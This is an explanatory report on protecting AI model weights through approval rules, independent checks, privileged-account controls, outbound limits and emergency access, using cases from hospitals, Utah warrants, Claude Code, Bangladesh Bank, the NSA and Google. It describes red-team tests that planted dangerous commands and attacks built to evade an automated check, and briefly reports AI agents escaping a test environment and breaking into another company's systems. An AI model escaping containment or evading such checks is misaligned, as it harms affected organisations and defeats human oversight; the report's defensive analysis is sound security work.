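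Observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses in 2016 as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of these. Nurses fully double-checked more than 93% of them, but only 36 of the checks were independent. A reviewer who did not know which doses a second nurse had checked then looked for errors. Any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error, so many were minor.

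Randomized simulations allow a cleaner comparison because researchers know which errors they planted. In a trial published in March 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines both alone and with an independent second checker. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to one method or the other.

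| Setting | Measure | Single check | Double-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney wards, double-check required | Errors per 100 doses | 71 | 72 |
| Sydney wards, double-check optional | Errors per 100 doses | 37 | 29 |
| 2026 simulation, all nurses | Planted errors found | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| 2026 simulation, five or more years' experience | Planted errors found | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| 2026 simulation, less than five years' experience | Planted errors found | 73.0% | 67.0% |
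| Douglass and colleagues | Pairs that found a planted dosing error | 9% | 33% |

The required checks in Sydney had no detectable effect on errors, but the optional ones were associated with fewer errors. This may be because nurses asked for a second opinion when they were unsure and then paid attention to the answer. But the researchers did not assign the optional checks at random, and nurses were more likely to do them when they weren't multitasking, so the checks may not have caused the whole difference.

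In the 2026 simulation, independent checking helped overall, but only about half as much as it would have if the nurses' mistakes had been unrelated. Two nurses who each caught 66.3% of errors would then have caught about 89% together, but the pairs caught 77.7%. Some errors were probably hard for everyone to spot. Some nurses also seem to have relaxed because a colleague would check after them. Less experienced nurses found 26% more errors when working alone than as the first of two checkers. In this group, the difference between single and double-checking was too small to rule out chance.

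The evidence on double-checking is thin overall. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good quality. One of those found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, another found no association, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US nonprofit, argued in response that hospitals should still use independent checks selectively (*Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*). The 2026 trial gives that position some support, at least for experienced staff.

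An AI developer should probably expect less from its approvers than these figures suggest. The nurses were looking for honest mistakes, whereas a thief will try to make a request for the weights look right.

### Approval rates for warrants and software commands

Search warrants resemble requests for access to weights more closely than medicines do. A police officer writes down what they want to search and why, and a judge who does not work for the police decides. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analyzed more than 33,000 applications that Utah police filed electronically over three years. Judges approved 93% on first submission and 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes, and judges opened, reviewed and approved one warrant in ten within 60 seconds.

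Judges spent hardly any more time on long warrant applications than on short ones, which suggests "only doing a perfunctory reading," as de Figueiredo told UConn Today in *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026). Good police applications may therefore not fully explain the high approval rate. The researchers also read a random sample of approved warrants and found cases in which review had clearly failed. The electronic system probably did not create the haste, since researchers who observed 84 warrant proceedings for a 1985 study recorded a median time of two minutes and 12 seconds.

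Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, approve requests at a similar rate. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they approve 97% of the tool's requests for permission to run a command. They reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting a task, so they don't approve everything automatically. But they may reject a plan only because they want a different design, not because they noticed a danger.

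Anthropic also commissioned a direct test, in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers use Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If two reviewers each had a 13.6% chance of catching such a command, and their mistakes were unrelated, at least one of them would catch it only about 25% of the time.

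Anthropic published these results to support replacing many of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also worked in an artificial environment and had no systems of their own to protect. Someone who approves access to model weights, and knows how much damage a theft would do, might perform considerably better. But the artificial setting is less able to explain the drop during a session, because it was there from the start.

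### Why approvers stop checking

The volume of requests is one cause of rubber-stamping (approving requests without checking them). The Claude Code testers did worse as requests accumulated, and *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that heavy workloads and interruptions were among the main reasons nurses skip or shorten checks. Volume can't be the whole explanation, though, since most testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

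The Citibank approvers' main problem was that they had too little information. Even if they had studied the three fields for longer, they would not have learned how much money would leave the bank. Approvers of weight access are in a similar position if they see a requester's name and the words "needed for evaluation," but not where the copy will go or whether a restricted interface would be enough.

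Approvers also defer to other people. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. At Citibank, the manager had already written "looks good" when the contractor saw the final warning. To stop the payment, the contractor would have had to question a client's manager over a message that did not indicate a problem.

Having several approvers can make each of them less careful, because the first expects the second to catch any mistake and the second assumes the first has already checked. This may be why the less experienced nurses did better alone. For the same reason, a developer that adds a third approver could get less careful work from the first two.

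Finally, approving a request usually has no bad consequences for the approver. Suppose one request in 1,000 is improper and an approver handles 200 a year. An approver who never reads any of them would go five years, on average, before letting through a bad one, and might not find out even then. But refusing a request can lead to an argument with a colleague the same day, so an approver can start approving everything without deciding to.

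### Fewer requests, with a stated scope

Software can reduce the number of requests that people have to review by rejecting those that break a fixed rule, such as requests to copy weights to an unapproved location. Restricted interfaces can remove the need for many others. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Combining its decisions with the testers' would have raised this only to 89.6%, because the testers caught six commands that the software allowed. The software can't fully replace people, however, because even after Anthropic strengthened it, it missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed to get past it.

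Too many approval requests can also lead people to switch off the procedure. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either used a mode that skips permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. An AI developer can withhold such options from researchers who need access to weights, but annoyed researchers may press managers to grant broader or longer permissions.

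Requiring a written reason gives limited protection against careless approval. The Utah police had to submit sworn explanations, yet judges seem to have skimmed many of them. Requiring a stated scope is more useful because software can enforce it even if the approver reads the request carelessly. If a researcher asks to read one model on one cluster until Friday, the storage system can refuse access to any other model, on any other cluster, or after Friday. The written reason is then mainly useful to investigators, who can compare it with what the researcher did.

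### Independent re-entry

Under independent re-entry, the second person enters the important details from an original source without seeing the first person's entry, and software compares the two. A second employee typing the $280 payment from the customer's instruction would almost certainly not have typed $81 trillion as well. Confirming a number already on the screen takes much less attention.

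To prevent the mistaken Revlon payment, the checker would have had to enter the intended result, about $8 million leaving the bank, and Flexcube would have had to compare it with the amount it was about to send. Re-entering the same fields would not have helped, because the checker would also have filled in only PRINCIPAL. For a request to access model weights, an approver could enter the destination, number of copies and end date from the approved project plan, and the storage system could compare them with the request before carrying it out.

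Independent checking lapses easily. The Sydney hospital had a detailed policy on it, but its nurses hardly ever followed the policy. Software can enforce the rule better by hiding the first entry until the second is complete, although it can't stop colleagues from reading the answer aloud. In the 2026 simulation, independent checking added about five minutes to each set of medicines, so a developer might reserve it for rare requests, such as copying the full weights.

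Later approvers would be less likely to defer to earlier ones if they could not see the earlier approvals. Having one approver judge whether access is needed and another judge whether it is secure also makes it harder for either to rely on the other.

### Planted requests and samples of past approvals

A developer can measure its approvers' attention by planting improper requests, as the research vendor did with the Claude Code testers. A test might ask for the full weights when the stated experiment needs only a restricted interface, or name a destination that doesn't match the project plan. The storage system must never carry out a test request, even if everyone approves it. Someone outside the approving team should keep a sealed list of the tests, so that a thief whose request is refused can't claim it was a test.

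Planted requests also give approvers a reason to read, since they know that any request might be a test and that somebody will notice if they approve it. The hospital and Claude Code studies did not measure this effect, so it is uncertain how long it would last. Approvers may learn to recognize the tests, for example if the tests always come from the same account, and go back to approving everything else without reading it.

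A small number of tests can give false confidence. An approver who catches all 20 planted requests could still be missing up to 14% of similar ones, at a 95% confidence level. The result also applies only to the kinds of problem tested, so an approver who always spots a wrong destination may never question a plausible experiment.

Sampling past approvals partly makes up for this because it covers real requests. A reviewer from another team takes a random sample, gathers the evidence that was available at the time and independently decides whether to approve each request. If a developer made 500 approvals in a year and five were improper, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them about 41% of the time. The developer can improve the odds by also reviewing every approval for a full copy of the weights and every decision made within a few seconds. The reviewer should not see the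 original decision first, because that would prime the reviewer as well.

Sampling is mainly useful for finding careless approvers and badly designed forms before a thief does. For instance, a reviewer might find that approvers could not have known where a copy was going, a problem that more training would not fix.

### What refusal rates can and can't measure

Refusal rates are easy to collect but can mislead. If only one request in 1,000 is improper, a perfect approver refuses 0.1% of requests, which is almost indistinguishable from refusing none. A low rate may also mean that the rule is working, because researchers have learned which requests are acceptable and no longer submit the others.

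A high refusal rate doesn't prove that review is careful either, because approvers may be rejecting forms with missing dates while accepting plausible lies. If managers set a target for refusals, approvers can meet it by rejecting harmless requests, which slows research without making the weights safer. The developer would learn more by recording why approvers refused requests and how often they narrowed a request's scope before approving it.

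Review times have similar problems. An approver who has already discussed a request by phone may need only ten seconds to approve it on screen, while another may leave the page open during lunch. Comparing review times for simple and complicated requests is more informative, as it was for the Utah warrants. If an approver spends the same few seconds on a routine renewal as on a new copy of the full weights, the developer has good reason to send that approver some planted requests.

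## Administrator accounts and the Bangladesh Bank theft

Even with independent, attentive approvers, a developer can lose its weights to someone who bypasses the approval process. Approval rules are usually enforced by software, and a person who controls the computer it runs on may be able to act without approval or change the rules. In February 2016, intruders who had taken over payment computers at Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, ordered transfers of nearly $1 billion from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They stole about $81 million.

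### Genuine messages that the bank had not approved

According to an FBI affidavit published by the US Department of Justice, the intruders began researching banks in Bangladesh online in October 2014. In January and February 2015, they sent Bangladesh Bank's staff emails from a supposed job applicant, with a link to what looked like a résumé. At least three of the bank's computers tried to download the file, which may be how the intruders first got in. They eventually reached the computers the bank used to send SWIFT messages. From there they could impersonate employees authorized to create and send payment orders. They also tampered with the bank's records of the orders, which delayed discovery.

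The New York Fed could confirm that the orders came from Bangladesh Bank's system, but not that anyone at the bank had agreed to them. A maker-checker rule normally runs inside the sending bank's software, and the receiving bank sees only the finished message. Requiring another approval inside the same software would have added little protection, because intruders who can impersonate two employees can probably impersonate a third. The intruders at Bangladesh Bank did not need to trick an approver, whereas the Bybit hackers had to trick the signers into using their keys, because each key was in a separate device.

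### What stopped most of the transfers

The first 35 orders reached New York on the morning of Thursday, February 4. It was already evening in Bangladesh, where the weekend starts on Friday. According to *How NY Fed fumbled over BB fund heist*, a Reuters investigation in The Daily Star, the orders did not name the banks that should pass the money on, so the Fed rejected them. The intruders corrected the format and sent all 35 again. This time five orders, worth $101 million, went through automatically.

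Fed staff held the other 30 to check whether they complied with US sanctions. The word "Jupiter" in the address of a Philippine bank branch drew particular attention, because an oil tanker and a shipping company of the same name were under sanctions for links to Iran. The recipient's bank stopped one of the five approved payments, $20 million to an account in Sri Lanka. Fortune (2016) attributed the payment's reversal to a misspelling.

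All these checks took place on systems the intruders did not control, but none was meant to detect a hijacked payment system. The sanctions match was a coincidence, and it did not protect all the money bound for the Jupiter branch. ISACA's *Lessons Learned From the Bangladesh Bank Heist* says the stolen $81 million ended up there.

The bank's payment history would have been a better guide. In the eight months to January 2016, the bank sent the Fed 285 payment orders, about 36 a month, and none to an individual. The intruders sent nearly a month's worth in about four hours, mostly to individuals. If the Fed had held every payment to an individual until the bank confirmed it through a separate channel, it would have caught all four payments that the thieves kept. But the Fed generally checked for unusual patterns the day after a payment.

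The Fed did ask Bangladesh Bank about 12 of the orders that Thursday, when it was nearly 4 a.m. in Bangladesh and nobody was there to answer. By then, the five payments had gone. Bangladesh Bank later asked the Philippine bank to stop the money, but the request arrived on a public holiday. If the Fed had waited for an answer before paying, the money would not have been sent. A storage system for weights should refuse an unusual transfer until someone confirms it, and the system should run on machines that the administrators of the approval software cannot change.

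### SWIFT's rules for privileged accounts

Two months after the theft, SWIFT issued a software update to help customers spot inconsistencies in their local records (Fortune, 2016). It has since set security rules for the systems that banks use to connect to its network. The 2026 version has 26 mandatory and six advisory controls, according to Deloitte.

One mandatory control covers operating system administrator accounts, which can install software and change almost anything on a machine. The 2025 wording, reproduced in the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) SWIFT Customer Security Controls Framework 2025* (2026), requires banks to restrict these accounts "to the maximum extent possible" and monitor their use. Administrators may use them only for jobs such as installation, maintenance and emergencies, and must use a less powerful account for everything else.

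Another control governs user permissions. Its 2022 text, reproduced by Securitm, requires different people to submit and approve a transaction. It also separates the role of payment-application administrator from that of security officer, and the role of network administrator from that of operating-system administrator. Banks must divide the permissions for changing security settings in the messaging software and hardware security modules (HSMs) so that nobody can bypass the two-person check. Bottomline's *Swift Customer Security Programme (CSP)*, a vendor's guide to the 2026 version, still lists segregation of duties and two-person checks under this control.

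According to Bottomline, the 2026 version also lists the "left" and "right" security officer accounts as privileged. In SWIFT's Alliance software, these two officers jointly approve changes to other users' permissions, so a thief who controlled both accounts could create new makers and checkers. Banks must now give these accounts the same protections as other privileged accounts, including multi-factor login.

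Finally, banks must keep transactions within expected limits, for example by using software that flags unusual payments before they are sent. This control would have been the most useful once the intruders were inside Bangladesh Bank's systems, because requiring one employee to submit a payment and another to approve it does not stop someone who can impersonate both. But the software has to run somewhere the intruders cannot reach, or they may be able to switch it off.

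SWIFT enforces its rules mainly through disclosure. Every user must report once a year whether it complies, and an independent assessor must check the report. BDO's *Swift Customer Security Programme v2026* explains that when a bank admits to falling short, SWIFT informs the bank's supervisor and lets the bank's counterparties see the result, but does not disconnect the bank.

### The NSA's two-person rule

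The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to restrict its administrators after Edward Snowden, a contract system administrator, took about 1.5 million documents. In June 2013 its director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that the agency had at least 1,000 system administrators, according to Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013). He announced that an administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present. The agency would also lock its server rooms and require two people to enter them. *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes a report that the NSA had some 15,000 sites to fix.

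Schneier points out in *Protecting Against Leakers* that two-person control can double personnel costs, and he considers it better to limit the number of people an organization has to trust. Alexander also planned to do this, by automating much of the work and cutting the number of administrators by 90%. Going from 1,000 administrators to 100 reduces the number of pairs who might collude from about 500,000 to about 5,000.

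By June 2015, the NSA had told Congress that it had completed 34 of 40 security measures. The Department of Defense Inspector General examined seven of the 40 at four sites and reported in August 2016 that the agency had fully carried out only two:

| Measure | Inspector general's finding |
|---|---|
| New model for system administration | Effective |
| Count of system administrators | Effective |
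| Two-person access to data centers and machine rooms | Partial |
| Two-stage login for administrators | Partial |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effective |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effective |
| Fewer people authorized to move data on removable media | Not effective |

The NSA had no guidance on who should manage the keys to its machine rooms, and auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites. If two administrators enter a room with unlocked racks, one can open a rack unrelated to their task while the other is busy. In 2018 the agency's inspector general again found that it had not carried out plans for multi-person access to data centers and equipment rooms, according to a Daily Beast article reposted on the Interesting People mailing list.

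These audits are evidence of how well the NSA implemented its rule, not of how many thefts the rule prevented. They deal with entry to rooms, and the public findings do not establish how often a second administrator actually watched the first one work, which was the part of Alexander's announcement most relevant to Snowden. Still, the NSA had a strong reason to act and its director's support, and after three years it had not finished the simpler job of controlling the doors. An AI developer should not assume that a two-person rule is working just because an executive has announced it.

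### Privileged roles in weight custody

Several kinds of administrator at an AI developer or its cloud provider could bypass an approval rule for model weights, even if they are not eligible to request access. Each of these roles needs a control that the person in it cannot remove alone.

| Role | Action that would defeat the rule | What should bind it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval-policy editor | Lowering the quorum or adding an exception | Several approvals for any policy change |
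| Identity-system administrator | Taking control of approvers' accounts | A second approval for changes to those accounts |
| Key manager | Releasing a decryption key without an approved request | An HSM that checks the approvals itself |
| Cloud administrator | Reading weights from storage or a server's memory | Keys released only to verified hardware |
| Log custodian | Deleting or altering access records | Separate log custody, with no access to weights |
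| Automated service account | Using its standing access for another purpose | Fixed tasks and limits on outbound data |

**Approval-policy editors** can do the most damage with the smallest change. Suppose a developer requires three approvals to copy the full weights. If two people can edit the policy, they can lower that requirement to two and then approve the copy themselves. Changing the policy should therefore require at least as many approvals as the most sensitive action it governs, and the existing quorum should apply until the change takes effect.

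Developers have published little about who does this job. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) combined public documents into a model of a typical frontier developer. The paper found named mechanisms for enforcing access control, but no named role responsible for writing the access policy. Developers may have assigned the job internally without saying so.

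Carlucci and colleagues also warn that reviewers who assess changes one at a time can miss their combined effect. For example, a developer might exempt one cluster from the rule for a training run, then exempt backups, then let the backup team use that cluster. Each change could have a good reason, but together they might let the backup team reach the weights without approval. Someone outside the team that edits the policy should periodically review the whole policy and list everyone who can reach the weights under it.

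Identity-system administrators run the company's login system. They replace lost security keys and update accounts when employees change jobs, so they may be able to take control of an approver's account. An administrator who controlled two such accounts could supply both approvals. The developer can reduce this risk by having the storage system keep its own list of approvers' security keys, separate from the login system. To replace a key on that list, an administrator would need approval from someone outside the identity team, and the approver whose key is being replaced should confirm the change in person. A waiting period before the new key works would give the real owner time to object.

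Key managers are responsible for the keys that decrypt stored weights. If a key manager releases a key whenever the approval software displays "approved," anyone who can falsify that display can get the key. The hardware security module (HSM) should instead check the approvers' digital signatures itself and release the key only for the request they signed. Changing the HSM's settings should also require a quorum, as SWIFT's rules imply for banks.

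**Cloud administrators** control the machines on which a model runs, so encrypting the stored files does not protect the weights from them if the machine decrypts the files into memory they can read. Thiergart and colleagues recommend AI chips that can prove their identity and configuration to a remote system, a process called attestation. With such chips, a developer could release the key as follows:

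1. The chip records a fingerprint of the software it loads when it starts.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key built into its hardware.
3. The developer's HSM checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
4. If both are correct, the HSM sends the decryption key in a form that only that chip can read.

An administrator who copied the files or inspected the rest of the server would then find only encrypted weights. Current chips do not fully provide this protection. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, and commercial products do not aim to resist physical attacks. Approved programs might also leak weights when someone combines them in an untested way. The list of approved software needs the same protection as the approval policy, because anyone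 who can add a program to the list can get the key released to that program.

Log custodians matter because a thief who can erase the evidence may have time to steal more. At Bangladesh Bank, the intruders tampered with the local records, but the New York Fed had its own record of what it had received. A developer can keep a similar independent record by immediately sending access logs to a system run by custodians who have no access to the weights. The administrators of the weight storage should be able to add to the logs but not delete from them. If the logs stop arriving, the storage system should stop approving new copies until someone finds out why.

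**Automated service accounts** belong to programs instead of people. An inference server uses one to load a model, and a backup program uses another to copy files overnight. Nobody can approve each of these actions, so two people should approve the program, the files it may read and the places it may send them. The account should work only on verified machines running that program. Otherwise, anyone who obtained its credentials would have standing access to the weights. The protection also depends on code review, so RAND's ban on bypassing code approval matters here.

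AI agents that hold credentials need at least the same restrictions, and they should not count toward a quorum. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. BDO cites the incident as a reason for banks to apply their existing controls more urgently.

### Limits on outbound data

Limits on outbound data, which Anthropic already uses, can protect the weights even when an administrator has defeated the other controls. They work for a model that serves the public because its answers are much smaller than its weights. A token of text takes up about four bytes, so a group of servers producing 10,000 tokens a second sends out roughly 3.5 gigabytes a day. If the developer caps the group's outbound traffic at twice that amount, copying out a one-terabyte model would take nearly five months.

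For a large service handling a million tokens a second, a single cap set in the same way would let a thief take the whole model in about a day and a half. The developer should therefore cap each small group of servers separately, so that a thief would have to control many groups at once to move the weights quickly. It should also watch for traffic that stays just under the cap, since a thief may be willing to take five months.

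An administrator who can raise the bandwidth cap with a command could remove the protection in seconds. Thiergart and colleagues call for a physical limit on bandwidth at the boundary of the systems that hold the weights. To raise the cap, someone would then have to enter the data center and change the equipment, which brings back the NSA's problem of making sure that two people enter the room and that the racks are locked.

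A small developer may not have enough staff to give every role to a different team, but it should at least keep the policy editors and log custodians separate from everyone who runs the storage, keys or cloud machines. If one engineer can both change the approval rule and erase the record of the change, the developer is relying on that engineer's honesty, no matter how many approvals it requires from everyone else.

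## Emergency access and Google's 2012 password-manager outage

An approval rule that stops thieves can also lock out the staff who have to repair a broken system. Organizations therefore set up in advance a way to bypass normal approval in urgent cases, called emergency or break-glass access. In 2012, Google's engineers discovered that their procedure for restarting a failed password manager depended on the password manager itself.

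### The combination inside the failed system

*Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how an internal password manager at Google failed on September 27, 2012. Employees used it to store and share passwords for outside services. Its developers had built it years earlier for a small group of system administrators. When the company's transportation team emailed thousands of employees about a new WiFi password for the commuter buses, the password manager could not handle the number of people looking it up. The main copy stopped responding, and the traffic went to the backup, which failed in the same way.

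The on-call engineer had no experience with such a failure, because the service had run for five years without an outage. Restarting it required a smart card for a hardware security module (HSM), and Google kept the cards in safes at several offices. Engineers in Australia could not open their safe because its combination was stored in the password manager. A colleague in California had memorized the combination of the safe there and took out a card, but the service still would not start. The Australians then drilled their safe open, which took an hour, and their cards produced the same error. After another hour, the engineers realized that a green light on the card reader did not mean the card was inserted correctly. They turned the card over, and the service restarted.

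The circular dependency had four links:

1. To restart the password manager, the engineers needed a smart card.
2. To get a card, they had to open a safe.
3. To open the safe, they needed its combination.
4. To look up the combination, they needed the password manager.

It was reasonable to keep the safe's combination in the password manager, and also reasonable to keep the card that unlocked everyone's passwords in the safe. Someone would have noticed that each depended on the other only by tracing the whole chain or trying to start the service with everything else switched off. Google now warns that rebuilding a system from scratch may reveal circular dependencies, and recommends testing this under controlled conditions.

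An AI developer could easily create a similar loop. Suppose it uses its own model to review code changes, and a faulty change takes the model down. Staff write a fix, but the review system can't approve it until the model is running again. The approval software for weights might also depend on the company's login system, while administrators need approval through that software to repair the login system.

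If employees can drill open a safe in an hour, so can a thief who is alone in the office. A safe that holds emergency credentials therefore needs an alarm, and its contents should not be enough to release the weights.

### How banks and technology companies design emergency access

Banks keep much of the two-person rule in their emergency arrangements. US regulators expect dual control over spare vault keys and a supervisor's approval for overrides, and they let a board member approve when a small credit union is short of staff. These arrangements allow a different second person or a different key, but one employee still cannot act alone. SWIFT's rules allow administrator accounts in emergencies, but banks must monitor their use.

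Technology companies more often let one person bypass the normal system. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues describe a bypass mechanism in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of the same Google book. It skips authorization completely, for example when a bad update wrongly locks out many staff. They would generally restrict it to the engineers responsible for keeping services running. For network access, those engineers must also be in a "panic room" with extra physical security. This is a deliberate exception, because Google normally doesn't trust a computer more for being inside its offices.

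Emergency credentials have to work when the usual login system fails. Google Cloud advises customers to create emergency users that are exempt from single sign-on, which lets employees use one login for many services. The trade site Practical 365 recommends changing the password after each use and keeping passwords and login devices offline in a physical safe instead of the company's usual password vault. Offline storage would have avoided the circular dependency in Google's outage.

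Google Cloud's emergency users have the highest administrator privileges and do not belong to any particular employee. This helps if the usual administrator has left, but the account name doesn't identify who used it. A developer could seal each credential in a numbered bag and have two people sign for it. The developer should not give these accounts permission to read weights, since repairing a login system does not require it.

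Short expiry is hard to arrange for emergency credentials. Google calls short-lived credentials a "time bomb" if an outage outlasts them, so emergency credentials have to last longer than any expected outage, which gives a thief more time to use a stolen one. If a company issues them on a fixed schedule, an outage may also begin just before they expire. A developer can partly avoid these problems by setting separate time limits for the credential and the access it opens. For instance, a sealed card could remain valid for a year but open a session of only one hour, which the responder would have to renew.

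An immediate alert gives someone a chance to stop misuse of emergency access. During one of Google's annual disaster exercises, engineers tested whether their break-glass credentials would work when the normal access services were down. According to Google, the security team confirmed that the correct alert fired and that the request was legitimate. Testing the login and the alert together is useful because an emergency login that works without triggering its alert is more dangerous than one that fails.

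Reviewing emergency access afterwards depends on a detailed record, which often doesn't exist. If an engineer opens a session that allows any command, the log may show only that the session began. Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many session-recording tools. They prefer narrow functions, such as one that restarts a particular program, because the log then records exactly what happened.

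At Google, an engineer's own team usually reviews their emergency access, since teammates can tell whether a colleague needed an unusual resource. A central team looks for attacks that affect several teams. If engineers keep using emergency access for the same task, the company probably needs a safer everyday way to do it. Frequent use also makes the alerts easier to ignore.

Drills matter because people forget procedures they seldom use. In the September 2012 outage, engineers did not know which way up to insert the card, which a drill might have taught them. Google advises scheduling regular practice and making emergency tools as similar as possible to everyday ones. It also advises keeping instructions available during an outage and giving responders another way to talk if the usual chat service is down or an attacker is reading it.

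### Whether anyone should be able to recover a lost key

NIST and RAND appear to give opposite advice about emergencies. NIST warns about dual authorization where safety requires an immediate response, while RAND's SL5 benchmark bars any recovery of lost keys. Gutmann's *Availability and Security* describes the general conflict, when something goes wrong, between shutting the system down for security and keeping it running for availability.

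A chemical plant illustrates NIST's concern. If a tank is leaking, the operator should not have to find a colleague before closing a valve. Waiting could injure people, while closing the valve unnecessarily would probably only interrupt production.

RAND's rule addresses a different danger, which is that someone who can't steal a key may pretend to have lost one and try to get access through the recovery procedure. At SL5, the attacker may have years to study the procedure and recruit the people who run it. Google makes a similar point about special accounts, such as those for senior employees, that are exempt from the normal process for canceling credentials. These accounts attract attackers because one successful theft could make the whole process ineffective.

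RAND limited its study to theft and copying of weights, and called protecting availability important but outside its scope, so its rule does not mean that secrecy matters more than availability in every setting. The SL5 draft standard lists availability as an objective alongside secrecy and integrity. But Thiergart and colleagues designed it mainly for a developer that is close to automating its own research, whose models they expect to be worth more inside the company than as a product. On the isolated network in their design, a lost key might halt research without cutting off the public.

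The main argument against irrecoverable keys is that a developer might destroy its own model. Rohatgi, in slides for a Stanford security course, gives storage encryption keys as an example of keys that can be worse to lose than to leak. A thief with a leaked key still needs the encrypted files, and the owner may have time to re-encrypt them under a new key. An owner who loses the only key can no longer decrypt the files. For a frontier model, that could mean repeating a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

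Irrecoverable keys also help saboteurs. Thiergart and colleagues expect hostile states to want either to acquire the most capable models or to stop rivals from having them. A state with the second aim could destroy a few small keys, without needing to take a terabyte of data out of the building.

A developer can reduce both risks by keeping more than one copy, each under its own key. With three copies, if each key independently has a 1% chance of being lost in a year, the chance of losing all three is one in a million. But a faulty update that erased every HSM would destroy all the keys at once. Even a 0.1% chance of this would make total loss about a thousand times more likely. The sites therefore need different custodians and should not install updates at the same time. Each extra copy also gives thieves another target, so the developer should keep no more than it needs.

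Splitting a key so that any three of five custodians can use it also gives some protection against lost shares without a separate recovery procedure. This seems compatible with RAND's rule, since nobody gets access by losing something. But the developer has to replace missing shares promptly, because losing a third would make the key permanently unusable.

With these precautions, RAND's rule is reasonable for the keys to a developer's most dangerous models. If a model has only one copy, or if its theft would do little harm, the risk of permanent loss probably outweighs the extra security.

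### Stopping a system and releasing weights

The advice from NIST and RAND conflicts less if a developer treats stopping a system and releasing the weights as separate actions. An urgent response usually requires stopping a system, while RAND's rule covers access. The table applies this distinction to four emergencies.

| Emergency | What one person can do immediately | What should still need another person |
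|---|---|---|
| Failed inference service | Restart approved software on approved machines | Reading the weights or sending them to a new location |
| Suspected theft in progress | Cut the network link and suspend accounts | Reconnecting the link or restoring the accounts |
| Need to shut a model down | Stop the model from running | Starting it again or deleting its weights |
| Lost keys | Suspend the missing key | Issuing a replacement or using a backup |

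Restoring a failed inference service rarely requires anyone to read the weights. An engineer can tell the servers to reload a model, and the servers' own restricted accounts can fetch it. If the approved machines are destroyed, the developer will need to send the weights somewhere else. It can prepare by approving a backup site in advance and storing an encrypted copy there, so that nobody has to evaluate a new destination during an emergency.

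Speed matters most in a suspected theft. The New York Fed asked Bangladesh Bank about suspicious orders only after some of the money was gone, and a developer that waits for a second opinion could likewise lose its weights. Google notes that canceling stolen credentials immediately may not always be the best choice. Investigators may, for example, want to watch an intruder before revealing that they have noticed. A developer can watch a login to an email account, but it should stop a transfer of weights.

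Reconnecting after a suspected theft needs more care, partly because the intruder may control the approvers' laptops. Google sometimes requires a user who starts a risky operation on a desktop computer to confirm it on a separately secured phone. Barrett and colleagues suggest this because all the approvers may use the same kind of centrally managed workstation, so one attack could compromise several of them. Two approvers with secured phones would be harder to impersonate, but the phone does not replace the second approver, since the same user controls both devices.

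Shutting a model down must also be separate from destroying it. Staff can restart a stopped model, but they can't restore deleted weights without another copy. One person should therefore be able to stop a model that is behaving dangerously, even if this interrupts every customer, but no one should be able to erase it alone. The stop control should not depend on the model or on the login system, which the emergency may have disabled.

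Lost keys are usually the least urgent of the four, because servers that already have the weights in memory can keep running while the custodians meet. But someone may suggest copying the weights out of a running server as a shortcut. That would be a new export of the full model, so the developer should require the same approvals as for any other copy.

The power to stop a system can also be abused. Google considers an attacker who tries to cancel every valid credential in a company at once, and suggests that each server reject any update that would cancel that server's own credentials. The attacker can then disable at most about half of the machines with one update. A developer can't limit an emergency stop this way, because a real emergency may require stopping everything. The developer can instead prepare a way for two people to restart the system quickly, and make sure that whoever triggered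 the stop can't block the restart.

### The cost of an outage and of a leaked copy

By a rough estimate, avoiding outages justifies only a small increase in the risk of theft. Suppose a service earns $10 million a day and loses all its revenue during ten four-hour outages a year. The outages cost about $17 million a year. Suppose also that letting any on-call engineer read the weights alone would prevent every outage, and that a stolen copy would cost the developer $1 billion. The change would be worthwhile only if it raised the yearly chance of theft by less than 1.7 percentage points.

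A theft would also harm people other than the developer. If the model could help someone build a weapon, and the total expected harm were $100 billion, the acceptable increase in the chance of theft would fall to about one in 6,000. These figures are invented, and the comparison overstates the benefit of emergency access because engineers can repair most outages without reading weights.

Besides reducing revenue, an outage may leave a hospital or an emergency service that relies on the model without a quick substitute. The developer can prepare by keeping an older, less dangerous model ready to take over. Customers would get worse answers for a few hours, but nobody would have to bypass the controls on the newest weights.

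### Emergencies that attackers create

An attacker may cause an emergency to get emergency access. Google gives the example of a system that checks whether credentials have been canceled but relies on another service for the correct time. If the system accepts every properly signed credential when it can't reach that service, an attacker can overload the connection and then log in with a credential the company canceled long ago. In another example, a malicious insider alters a backup and then forces the company to restore from it.

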